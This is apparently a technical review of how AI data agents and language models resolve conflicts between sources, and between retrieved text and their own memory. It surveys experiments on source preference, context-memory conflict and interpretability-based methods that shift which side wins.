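Suppose a manager at a software company asks, "What was our revenue last quarter?", and the sales records show $6.0 million while the finance records show $4.2 million. Both are right, because sales counts the full value of a contract on the day the customer signs, while finance counts revenue as the company provides the service. If a customer signs a one-year contract for $120,000 with one month left in the quarter, sales adds $120,000 to the quarter and finance adds $10,000.

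Most of the signals don't help the agent choose between the sales figure of $6.0 million and the finance figure of $4.2 million. Both sets of records were updated last night, and both come directly from the department responsible. If eight sales dashboards repeat the $6.0 million and only one finance report gives the $4.2 million, relying on agreement would lead the agent to choose the wrong figure for a board report.

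The agent can check whether the difference is legitimate by reconciling the figures. Of the $6.0 million in new contracts, the company earned $1.1 million during the quarter and will earn the other $4.9 million later. It also earned $3.1 million from contracts signed in earlier quarters, which brings the total to finance's $4.2 million. If the sums didn't match, at least one of the records would probably contain an error, and the agent should report that instead of choosing a figure.

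A curated source would settle which figure to lead with. Its entry might define "revenue" as the finance figure, call the sales figure "bookings", and reserve bookings for sales targets. The agent could then reply that revenue was $4.2 million, and add that new contracts worth $6.0 million explain the higher number on the sales dashboards. Without such an entry, the agent should ask which figure the manager means or give both with their definitions. Anthropic's template for warehouse instructions has a section for terms like this, with a list of possible meanings and an instruction to always clarify which one applies. The worst reply would be the average, $5.1 million, because it matches neither definition.

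### Which sources models favour on their own

Experiments from 2026 suggest that models prefer some sources to others and that some of these preferences are reasonable, but that a company shouldn't rely on them in place of a declared order of trust.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The two tables in each pair differed in one value, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

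Repetition reversed this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice and the government's appeared once, all the models favoured the social media version, with an average shift of about 30 points. Two different users with identical tables produced a shift of about 34 points, but one table carrying both users' names produced a shift of only 6. The models were responding mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of people who vouched for it. Telling them to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. A company has much the same problem when an outdated definition is pasted into several wiki pages, which is another reason to delete near-duplicates. The models had to choose an answer without any reasoning, though, so current agents may be less easily swayed.

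Models also prefer different sources for different subjects. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models items that were identical except for the named source. When the models chose papers for a seminar, they picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medicine and 19% of the time for computer vision, which is sensible because a journal's authority depends on the field. Less sensibly, one model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its social media handle. Telling models to ignore their source preferences mostly did not work.

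In realistic searches, these preferences can outweigh what an item offers. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 agents search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They ran each list of results repeatedly, moving every item through every position, so that position couldn't explain the choices. Then they compared pairs in which one item met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. When an agent chose exactly one of the two, it took the worse item a median of 68% of the time if that item came from a source the model favoured and the better one came from a source it avoided. This fell to 19% when both sources were neutral, and to 2% when the better item came from the favoured source and the worse one from the avoided source. Hiding the source names weakened the preference, so the names had an effect.

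Song and colleagues found stronger preferences in the newer models of two families, so better models may not solve this. But they studied well-known websites. A model has probably learned little in training about the reputation of a company's internal tables, so it would have to judge them by their labels and wording.

Labels on search results have had little effect on agents so far. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in search results with wrong ones and measured how often agents repeated them. Six models did so 75.4% of the time with no label, 70.3% when a label gave the result's reliability as "Low", and 74.9% when it was "High", although the experimenters had told the models to consider the labels. The rate varied only between 71.1% and 72.4% when the label named Reuters, Wikipedia, Reddit or X as the source.

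The plausibility of the wrong answer mattered far more. Across 14 models, agents repeated a believable wrong answer, such as a former chancellor's name instead of the current one's, 68.0% of the time. They repeated made-up names and implausible numbers 36.9% of the time, and answers to an unrelated question 12.6% of the time. This is a problem for business data, where the wrong number usually comes from a real table and looks believable.

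*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) found a similar weakness in Claude Opus 5 on a small artificial task. The model had to report the colour code assigned to an item or decline to answer, and its only evidence was a stored record. When the record was wrong, the model repeated it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when additional fields marked the record as unchecked. Those fields did reduce the model's use of correct records, from 11 of 12 trials to 3.

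In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that could check the assignment against a reliable source. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that giving a model a reliable source to consult helps more than attaching a warning to an unreliable one.

Position and repetition mattered less in a test of agents that write long research reports. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, slipped misleading documents into the search results for 100 research tasks. One such document raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average. Placing misleading documents at the front of the results (66.2%), throughout them (65.5%) or at the back (64.5%) made little difference. Adding more of them had no consistent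 effect, contrary to what Schuster and colleagues found. This may be because many of the false conclusions concerned things that don't exist, such as an invented method, so few genuine sources would have contradicted them directly and extra copies would have had little left to outweigh. The document's style and the apparent authority of the institution behind it did affect how often agents adopted the conclusion.

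The safest approach for a company is to enforce its own ranking of sources, as described earlier, and leave less of the ranking to the model. Asking the agent to double-check helps less. In Yang and colleagues' tests, telling the agent to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the rate at which it adopted wrong search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, without reducing accuracy when the results were correct.

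### What developers' published norms say

Anthropic and OpenAI publish general norms for how their models should treat the material they read. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should treat documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but shouldn't simply carry them out. The constitution leaves Claude to judge how reliable a source is. Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and it should be sceptical of low-quality websites.

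OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives quoted text, attached files and tool outputs no authority to instruct the model by default. This rule protects against instructions planted in a web page to take control of an agent, but it does much less to prevent factual errors. An agent could follow it perfectly and still report a count of 1,312,000 active users from the wrong table, because the count contains no instructions to ignore.

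The norms do affect where a company should put its ranking of sources. Both documents give weight to instructions from the business that deploys the model. If the company writes "use the finance table for revenue" in the agent's standing instructions, the agent has reason to obey. If the agent retrieves the same sentence from a wiki page, the sentence is only evidence of what somebody once wanted, and anyone who can edit the page could have written it.

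## When retrieved text contradicts what the model remembers

Even an agent with a clear ranking of sources can go wrong, because the text it retrieves may contradict what the model learned in training (its parametric knowledge). This disagreement is called a context-memory conflict, and it can lead to two opposite mistakes.

When a source contradicts the model's memory, an agent can make the mistake of keeping a wrong memory even though the source is right. Suppose the governed table shows 840,000 weekly active users, but the agent reports 600,000 because the model learned that figure from an old press article. The agent can also follow a wrong source when the memory is right. If a table of office locations lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, the agent may repeat the error even though it would have answered "Canberra" without the table.

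Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, call these mistakes prior bias and context bias, and define each as a conditional probability:

prior bias = P(answer wrong | source right, memory wrong)

context bias = P(answer wrong | source wrong, memory right)

A model would have a context bias of zero if it ignored every document, and a prior bias of zero if it repeated every document. A test that measures only one of these biases can therefore give a perfect score to a model that never weighs documents against what it remembers.

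### Why one fixed rule cannot avoid both mistakes

The best response depends on whether the source is right and whether the memory is right:

| | Source right | Source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | Give the answer they share | Keep the remembered answer |
| **Memory wrong** | Follow the source | Reject both and say so |

An agent that always trusts the source, or always trusts its memory, fails whenever the one it trusts is wrong. Which rule does less harm depends on how often the source and the memory are right. Let *s* be the probability that the source is right and *m* the probability that the memory is right, and assume the two are independent. Always following the source gives an accuracy of *s*, and always following memory gives *m*. A perfect judge, who picks the right answer whenever the source or the memory has it, would reach 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*).

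If a model's memory is right 60% of the time and its source is right 95% of the time, always following the source gives 95% accuracy, and perfect judgement between the two gives 98%. Only the source is right on 38% of questions, and a model that kept its wrong memory on 8% of these questions would lose the 3-point gain even if it caught every error in the source. If the source is right only 70% of the time, perfect judgement adds 18 points, and the model could keep its wrong memory on almost two thirds of the questions where only the source is right before losing that gain. Following the source is therefore a good default when the source is well maintained, while an agent reading the open web has more to gain from judgement.

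Small models already trust tool results almost blindly. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 542 factual questions, then gave them a tool result that the researchers had made right or wrong. When the four models trained to follow instructions were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When they were wrong and the tool was right, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases. Two people who judged 100 such conflicts generally preferred a reply that mentioned the disagreement to one that silently picked a side.

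### How researchers test for it

In the basic experiment, researchers ask a model a question with no supporting text and record its answer. They then write a passage that gives a different answer, put it before the question, ask again and count how often the model switches.

Early studies differed widely on how often models follow a passage that contradicts what they remember, apparently because of how researchers wrote the passages. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two of these studies. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2023) used fluent passages that argued for the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. According to Jeripity Venkata, a passage with a swapped name still contains clues that fit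 the original answer, while a freshly written passage does not.

A later experiment fits this explanation. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false claim either as a single sentence or as a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words). Every model was more likely to give the false answer after the passage than after the single sentence, by a median of 19 percentage points.

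*ClashEval*, by Wu and colleagues, varied the size of the error in the supporting documents for 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. A dose, for example, could be anywhere from a tenth of the correct value to ten times as much. GPT-4o adopted the wrong value in 60.8% of cases where its own answer had been right, and Claude Opus did so in 31.3%. Both models, which date from 2024, rarely made the opposite mistake of keeping a wrong answer when the document was right, doing so in about 4% of cases.

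Wu and colleagues found that models followed a document less often when its value was further from the truth, and so less plausible. Models also followed it less often when they were more confident in their own answer, measured by the probability they gave that answer before seeing the document. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

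Both tendencies are sensible, but they give little protection against small errors. A dose 20% too high is dangerous partly because it looks reasonable. *MillStone* (2025) describes a similar finding from ConflictBank, a 2024 dataset of 533,000 claims with evidence, in which plausible conflicts close to a model's existing knowledge confused it more than explicit factual errors did.

### The effect depends on the task

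A model can seem to follow retrieved text in one experiment and resist it in another because the two tasks require different things. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, tested this by keeping the facts the same and changing the task. They first established what each of six models answered from memory, counting only answers that stayed the same across several phrasings of a question. They then prepared passages that agreed with the remembered answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to an alien dance party.

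Contradictions made little difference when the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. But when they had to answer questions using only the passage, all six did worse if it contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary frontier model tested, dropped the most, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its beliefs.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 answered correctly 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and only 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. So whichever source GPT-5.2 was told to use, the other interfered. Stronger or weaker instructions changed the scores but not this pattern.

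Jeripity Venkata varied the situation as well as the instruction. The test used 450 questions on facts such as who directed a film, and the contradicting "document" was a single sentence naming the wrong person. In one condition, all five models saw this sentence directly before the question. In another, they first answered from memory and then read that a new source disagreed. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata also told the models which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

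| | Sentence shown with question | After the model had answered | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | about 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | about 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | about 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | about 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | about 100% | 70.8% |

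The instruction had the largest effect by far. Most models also switched less often when they had already answered, especially on well-known subjects. Claude switched 95.3% of the time on the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers and 71.7% on those with the most. Gemini barely showed this difference. DeepSeek's rate in the second column is low partly because it hedged about a quarter of the time, giving neither answer.

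Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the switches replaced one wrong answer with another. These figures therefore don't measure how often a false sentence turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a model can ignore a document when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly failed in *Task Matters*, while GPT-5.5 mostly succeeded in Jeripity Venkata's test. The newer model may be better at this, but the tests also differed. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors, and the document was a single sentence, which is probably less persuasive than the full passages in *Task Matters*. The test's design also explains the perfect compliance with the instruction to use "only the document". The answer was in the sentence word for word, so the task was close to the copying task that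 Sun and colleagues' models completed with little trouble.

This suggests that a company's standing instruction to take figures only from the governed source will work very well when the agent just has to read a number from a table. It will probably work less well when the agent has to reason from a definition that differs from what it learned in training. It is probably also safer for the agent to consult the source before drafting an answer, because an agent that drafts from memory has already committed to an answer by the time it checks.

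### What it costs to make a model doubt its sources

Telling a model to follow its source gives no protection when the source is wrong. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation), Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. For each question, they gave the model the misconception as its only retrieved text. It answered 15.0% correctly. The researchers did not run the same questions without the text, so the model might have answered some of them incorrectly anyway.

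They also tried having the model look for conflicts. The model states the answer the passage implies and its own answer, compares them, identifies the claim on which they differ, and judges whether that claim is believable. Accuracy on the misconceptions rose to 62.0%. On 2,250 other questions with deliberately falsified passages, it rose from 63.0% to 78.1%. Simply telling the model to override the passage where it conflicted with established facts achieved most of the gain on those questions, raising accuracy to 73.5%.

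The procedure did harm when the passages were sound. With the original passages for the same 2,250 questions, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.2%. If *f* is the share of passages that are false, the procedure improves overall accuracy only when

15.1 × *f* > 17.7 × (1 − *f*)

which means that more than 54% of the passages must be false. With a source that is wrong 5% of the time, overall accuracy would be about 84% without the procedure and 68% with it. A company with a reasonably accurate source should therefore not use this form of doubt on every question. It might still use a conflict check to decide which answers a person should review, since the check would then not have to change the answer.

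Chen and colleagues also tried the procedure on three Claude models. It improved the models' accuracy on falsified passages by only 2.2 to 4.6 points, but they had less room to improve because they started at 76.0% to 79.4%. Gemini had written the false passages, which may have made them more likely to mislead Gemini than Claude.

### When the user disagrees as well

Users often include a belief in their question. A manager might write, "I think we have about 1.3 million active users, is that right?" In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how models weigh such claims against documents and their own memory. They gave 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic. Before each question, they added a right or wrong claim attributed to the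 user, one attributed to a document, or both.

Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. This is the right preference for an agent with a curated source, but it is weak, because the user's influence on the odds of a correct answer was on average about 90% of the document's. The difference almost disappeared when the claims referred to details of the question instead of just stating an answer, so a manager who gives a plausible reason for the 1.3 million could influence the agent about as much as the table does.

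The models were also poor at telling helpful claims from harmful ones. When their own answer was wrong, they accepted a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the question set and the source of the claim. When their own answer was correct, they kept it against a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time. In every comparison, at least two thirds of the models showed this pattern, which Li, Chu and colleagues call "impressionable".

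Telling one model, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, to rely only on its own knowledge raised its resistance to wrong claims from 45.3% to 56.5% and left it as willing to accept correct ones. This looks better than the trade-off Chen and colleagues found, but a model can check a claim about an arithmetic problem by working it out, which it can't do for a claim about how many people used a product last week.

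### Whether more capable models follow sources more or less

A more capable model could be either more or less likely to follow a document that contradicts what it remembers. It remembers more facts, and those memories are harder to override, which could lead it to reject the document. But it also reads better and follows instructions more closely, including an instruction to use the document.

Fouilhé and colleagues compared models ranging from the small GPT-2 of 2019 to Qwen3-32B, on facts such as capitals, authors and company founders. Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o-mini on questions whose supporting text contained a false name. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied two older families of up to 13 billion parameters. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*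 (2026) reports a different kind of test, in which nine open-weight models turned structured data, some of it false, into sentences. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, summarises several years of work by one research group. Their results point in different directions:

| | Larger models compared with smaller ones |
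|---|---|
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Rely more on memory (rank correlation with size: +0.53) |
| Or | Override the text more: 42.5% at 72 billion parameters, 33.1% at 7 billion, 34.9% at 1.5 billion |
| Kukreja and colleagues | Resist false statements four times as well, but copy arbitrary words twice as readily |
| *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* | Are generally more faithful to the data; false data reduces faithfulness by only about 1% of the scale |
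| Augenstein | Use retrieved text better on average |

Part of the conflict comes from differences in the tasks. Fouilhé and colleagues put a false statement before a question or an unfinished sentence and did not tell the model which source to use, so it could draw on either the statement or its memory. A model that turns data into sentences has the clear task of expressing the data it received, which is closer to what a data agent does after running a query.

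Larger models also appear more resistant to contradicting text partly because smaller models have memorized less. Several small models in Fouilhé and colleagues' test could not name the author of a single book without help, so they had no remembered answer for the text to contradict. The effect of size remained for facts that most models could recall, such as capitals, but it was weaker (+0.48, against +0.81 for book authors).

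The results also depend on how they were measured. Or counted an answer as present if its average probability per token exceeded 5%, so the override rates may include cases in which the model still gave the document's answer a higher probability. In the sentence-writing test, the penalty for false data was 0.049 points under Kimi K3, the test's grader, and 0.177 when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview graded the same outputs.

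A question's wording and a model's later training can matter more than the model's size. Rewording a plain question as a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of..." changed how often Qwen3-14B relied on memory by up to 95 points. Training after the initial stage made Qwen3 models rely on memory 12.7 points less on average, but made the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3 rely on it 20.9 points more. A company therefore can't predict from a model's size how the model will treat the company's documents.

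There is less evidence on stronger commercial models, but it is more useful. In Jeripity Venkata's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed instructions to use the document or to ignore it, while Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 often failed to ignore it. The three commercial models were easier to steer, which is different from relying on documents more or less. Being easier to steer may not solve the problem, since GPT-5.2 had the largest drops of the six models in *Task Matters* under both kinds of instruction. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models will probably be more reliable at following an explicit rule about which source to use, but following it won't help them detect when the source is wrong.

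### A software library that changed after training

Programming provides a natural version of the experiment, because software libraries change after a model's training ends. For *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries, all released after December 2023. In one update, SciPy's developers removed a histogram function and told programmers to use NumPy's version instead. The researchers gave 11 models a description of each change and asked for a short program that used the new version.

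With only the description, 74.6% of the programs used the update at least partly, and 42.6% of those ran successfully. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.4%. Larger models were more likely to use the update but not consistently better at producing code that ran. Asking the models to check their code against the documentation and correct it helped more, and combining this with step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate by about 11 points.

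Stale memory explains only some of these failures. Among programs that didn't use the update, 42.1% left it out and 16.4% used the old version. Among programs that used the update but didn't run, wrong parameters caused 26.6% of the failures. Of the 270 changes, 97 introduced new functions, so the models had no old version to remember. The study therefore mixes failures to let go of an outdated fact with failures to apply an unfamiliar one. The models also dated from 2023 to early 2025, and they couldn't run their programs and see the errors, whereas a coding agent normally can.

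An agent that runs its code would catch many of these failures, but not those in which the old function still works. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tests this case with libraries that offer both a current function and a deprecated one, which the maintainers advise against using and may later remove. When models had to move code to a new version of a library, one method of supplying version information produced working programs 74.4% of the time, but only 45.1% of the programs worked without using a deprecated function. The working programs that did use one ran normally, so the agent would have seen no error message indicating that its knowledge was out of date. Retrieving documentation led to the least use of deprecated functions among the methods compared.

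### How far this applies to private company data

Most of these experiments use contradictions that are invented and that concern public facts. Both features probably lead models to reject the text more often than a company's agent would reject a good source.

Real retrieved text seldom contradicts a model so directly. Augenstein's group found this by comparing artificial tests with a dataset they built of claims and evidence from web pages. Models also went against the real text less often than the artificial tests implied. They were more likely to use a document when it was written in direct, assertive language and when it closely matched the question. A short entry that defines weekly active users has both qualities.

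A model also has little or no memory of private facts that could conflict with a source. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that this makes it more likely to follow the source, since four of the five models followed contradicting text more often on obscure subjects than on famous ones, and a private table is more obscure than any film on Wikipedia. *MemoReason* (2026) describes a more direct way to study this, which is to replace the familiar people, companies, dates and numbers in a document with fictitious ones while keeping the structure and the reasoning needed to answer unchanged. Comparing a model's answers on the two versions shows how much its familiarity with the original details affects its reasoning.

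Memory can still interfere where private data overlaps with public knowledge. A large company's user numbers and revenue appear in the press, and a model may have learned last year's figures. Augenstein's group found that facts that change over time were harder to correct with a document than facts that never change. This is a problem for companies, because changing facts are the main reason to consult a source. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by how often people had edited each subject's Wikidata entry, but that test consisted mostly of stable facts about films and books.

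Ordinary words cause a subtler conflict. A model's training data contains thousands of explanations of "active user", "revenue" and "last week", and a company may define any of these terms differently. If the entry says that "last week" means the last complete calendar week, the agent has to use that definition instead of the more common one, which counts back seven days. The model may treat the entry as correct and still write a query for the past seven days. None of these experiments measures how often that happens with business definitions, though *Task Matters* suggests that the risk is greater when the agent has to reason from the entry than when it only has to copy a number.

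Without a competing memory, an agent is also less able to notice when a source is wrong. An agent that remembers Canberra as Australia's capital may notice if a table lists another city. With a private count, it can only judge whether the number looks plausible.

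## What happens inside the network, and methods that change which side wins

Several research groups have traced how a model settles on an answer when a retrieved text contradicts its memory, and have built methods to change the outcome. Most of these methods push the model towards the text or towards its memory. It is harder to determine which of the two is right, and only some methods are designed to do so.

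### How the two answers meet

A language model represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts, which both add their output to the vector. The first is a set of attention heads, each of which assigns weights to earlier tokens and copies over a mixture of their information, mostly from those with the highest weights. The second is a feed-forward layer, which works on one token at a time. Each of its units adds a stored vector when a certain pattern is present in the token's vector. Researchers often treat feed-forward layers as the place where a model stores most of its facts.

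Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave an older model, GPT-2 XL, a false sentence such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital. They switched off parts of the network and measured how the probability of the answer changed. Early feed-forward layers added information to the vectors for the words in the prompt. Attention heads then moved information about the question to the last token, where the model produces its answer, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer.

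Some of these late heads seemed to fetch "Paris" from memory and others "Rome" from the text, so Jin and colleagues called them memory heads and context heads. When they removed context heads, the average share of answers from memory across eight models rose from 49.7% to 93.7%. When they removed memory heads, the share of answers from the text rose from 50.3% to 88.8%.

### Why switching off single heads is unreliable

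The division of heads into two kinds does not hold when the false text becomes more persuasive. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested the heads of a small model, Gemma-2b, with a single false sentence and with a coherent false paragraph. They picked the four strongest memory heads, meaning those whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after the single sentence. After the paragraph, removal had the opposite effect for two of the four. Removing one of these two raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 after the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the paragraph.

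Combining changes didn't reliably help either. After a false paragraph, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry both memory and context. They show how this can arise in a two-layer toy model with two tasks: recalling a fact about a word, and repeating whatever followed a word earlier in the text. One head can learn both tasks, and ordinary training produces such a head in a simplified setting. When a prompt contains cues for both tasks, the stronger association determines the answer.

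Their own method, Just Run Twice, has four steps:

1. Scale the output of each head up or down, one head at a time, on four example prompts, and record how the probability of the desired answer changes.
2. Discard every head that does harm in any type of conflict, and keep about five of the best.
3. Run the model normally on a new question and save the outputs of those heads.
4. Run it again, adding scaled copies of the saved outputs to strengthen or weaken each head.

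Just Run Twice takes its saved outputs from an undisturbed run, so a change to one head can't distort the correction for the next. After reading false paragraphs, Gemma-2b gave the true answer 0.2% of the time, averaged over six sets of facts. Just Run Twice raised this to 73.4%, compared with 52.7% for a version that runs once and 42.4% for Jin and colleagues' head removal. Accuracy without any false text hardly changed. When the researchers set the method to favour the text instead, Gemma's average on five other tests rose from 45.0% to 66.2%.

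The method requires a second run for every question and some test data to choose how strongly to scale the heads. Someone must also decide in advance which side to favour.

### Raising the scores that the source supports

Context-aware decoding leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the scores from which the model picks each next token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, have the model compute these scores with the retrieved text and again without it:

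adjusted score = score with text + α × (score with text − score without text)

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. One of their examples asks how many World Cups Argentina has won. The retrieved text lists 1978, 1986 and 2022, but an older model still answers "Two". Suppose that only "Two" and "Three" are possible, and that they have these invented scores:

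| | Score of "Two" | Score of "Three" | Probability of "Three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the text | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| With the text | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| Adjusted, α = 1 | 2 + (2 − 3) = 1 | 1 + (1 − 0) = 2 | 73% |

The text moved the model towards "Three", but not far enough to change its answer. The adjustment doubles that movement, and "Three" wins.

When a question's supporting document contained a swapped name, context-aware decoding raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the document from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, which already followed documents well, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and lost 3 points on the unaltered documents. According to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), the method doubles the computation because the model has to process every token twice.

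### Muting the layers linked to memory

*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3-8B's answers that followed a document with those that didn't. In a group of middle-to-deep feed-forward layers, more units were active when the model ignored the document. The method switches off the eight layers with the largest difference, then trains the model further to give the documented answer and to make that answer more probable with the document than without it.

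Across six question sets where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, the method raised the share of answers matching the document from about 63% to 70% and reduced the share matching the wrong memory from about 11% to 6%. The two parts of the method largely duplicate each other, since training alone also reached about 70% matching the document and muting alone reached 69%. Adding muting to training mainly prevented a few more answers based on the wrong memory.

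Switching off eight layers made the model much worse at answering correctly without a document. Switching off ten also sharply reduced its use of documents, so these layers evidently do more than store facts.

Part of what training adds may already be present in the untrained model. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tests this by steering, or adding a fixed vector to a model's internal state while it runs. On 137 questions, steering raised the rate of following the source from 46.7% to 58.4% without training. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised it to 75.9%, so steering achieved 40% of the gain from training.

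### Training the balance

A model can also learn when to disregard the source. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning method called Knowledgeable-R1. For each training question, the model writes some answers with a document and others from memory, and the training program scores them all for correctness. It then trains the model, with the document in the prompt, to favor whichever kind of answer scored better.

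Documents are usually helpful, so a model trained this way could stop using its memory. To prevent this, the program reduces the penalty for memory answers that do worse than document answers. In the main experiment, half of the training documents were correct and half were wrong.

The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column is for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model only practises answering with documents.

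| | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct document, one fact | 74.4% | 80.0% | 80.9% |
| Correct document, several steps | 65.7% | 77.6% | 75.1% |
| Wrong document, one fact | 11.3% | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| Wrong document, several steps | 13.5% | 26.9% | 43.9% |

Ordinary training on a mixture of good and bad documents therefore produced much of the gain. Knowledgeable-R1 added 17 points on wrong documents that required several steps of reasoning, but lost 2.5 points on correct ones. On wrong documents, it still beat ordinary training when only 1% of its training documents were wrong, which matters for a company whose source contains few errors. The experiments ran on eight H100 processors, and the agent's developer would have to repeat the training for each new model.

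### Making the conflict explicit before answering

*TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang, 2025) breaks the retrieved text into short facts, such as "Argentina – World Cups won – three", and links them into chains. For each chain relevant to the question, the system measures how uncertain the model is about its answer with and without the chain. If a chain makes the model much less certain, the system treats the chain as contradicting the model's memory. The system keeps these chains, and the model answers from them.

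With GPT-4o-mini, the method raised average accuracy on four question sets from 68.6% with ordinary retrieval to 78.8%. It also did slightly better than ordinary retrieval when there was no conflict. It takes considerably more computation per question, because the model must extract the facts and then produce up to eleven trial answers before the final one.

Finding a conflict doesn't show which side is right. TruthfulRAG treats the retrieved text as correct, so if a false document contradicts a correct memory, the filter will tend to select the false statement and pass it on. Peng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Unreliable Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, assume that either side may be wrong. Their system writes out the model's stored knowledge, or retrieves more text if the model is uncertain, and uses three agents to derive rules, analyse the conflicts and resolve them.

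In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the model three extra signals: whether the text is relevant, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer without it. They report that this cuts by 29.3 points the rate at which misleading text overrides a correct memory. But their detailed results show the rate rising from 19.5% to 61.9% for Llama-3-8B, on a measure they label as better when lower. Either the label or the claim is wrong, so we can't tell from these results whether the method resists errors.

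### When the source is wrong

A method that always gives the source more weight also gives its errors more weight. The World Cup example can be changed so that the text wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, with "Canberra" replacing "Two" and "Sydney" replacing "Three". If the scores stay the same, ordinary decoding gives "Canberra" a probability of 73%, while context-aware decoding gives "Sydney" 73%.

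Many tests, including the swapped-name test that Shi and colleagues used, can't reveal this problem because they count agreement with a false document as success. On ConFiQA, a set of questions with invented facts, ParamMute's score for single facts rose from 26% to 81% because the model repeated more of the inventions. Knowledgeable-R1's tests use false documents from the same collection but count repeating them as an error.

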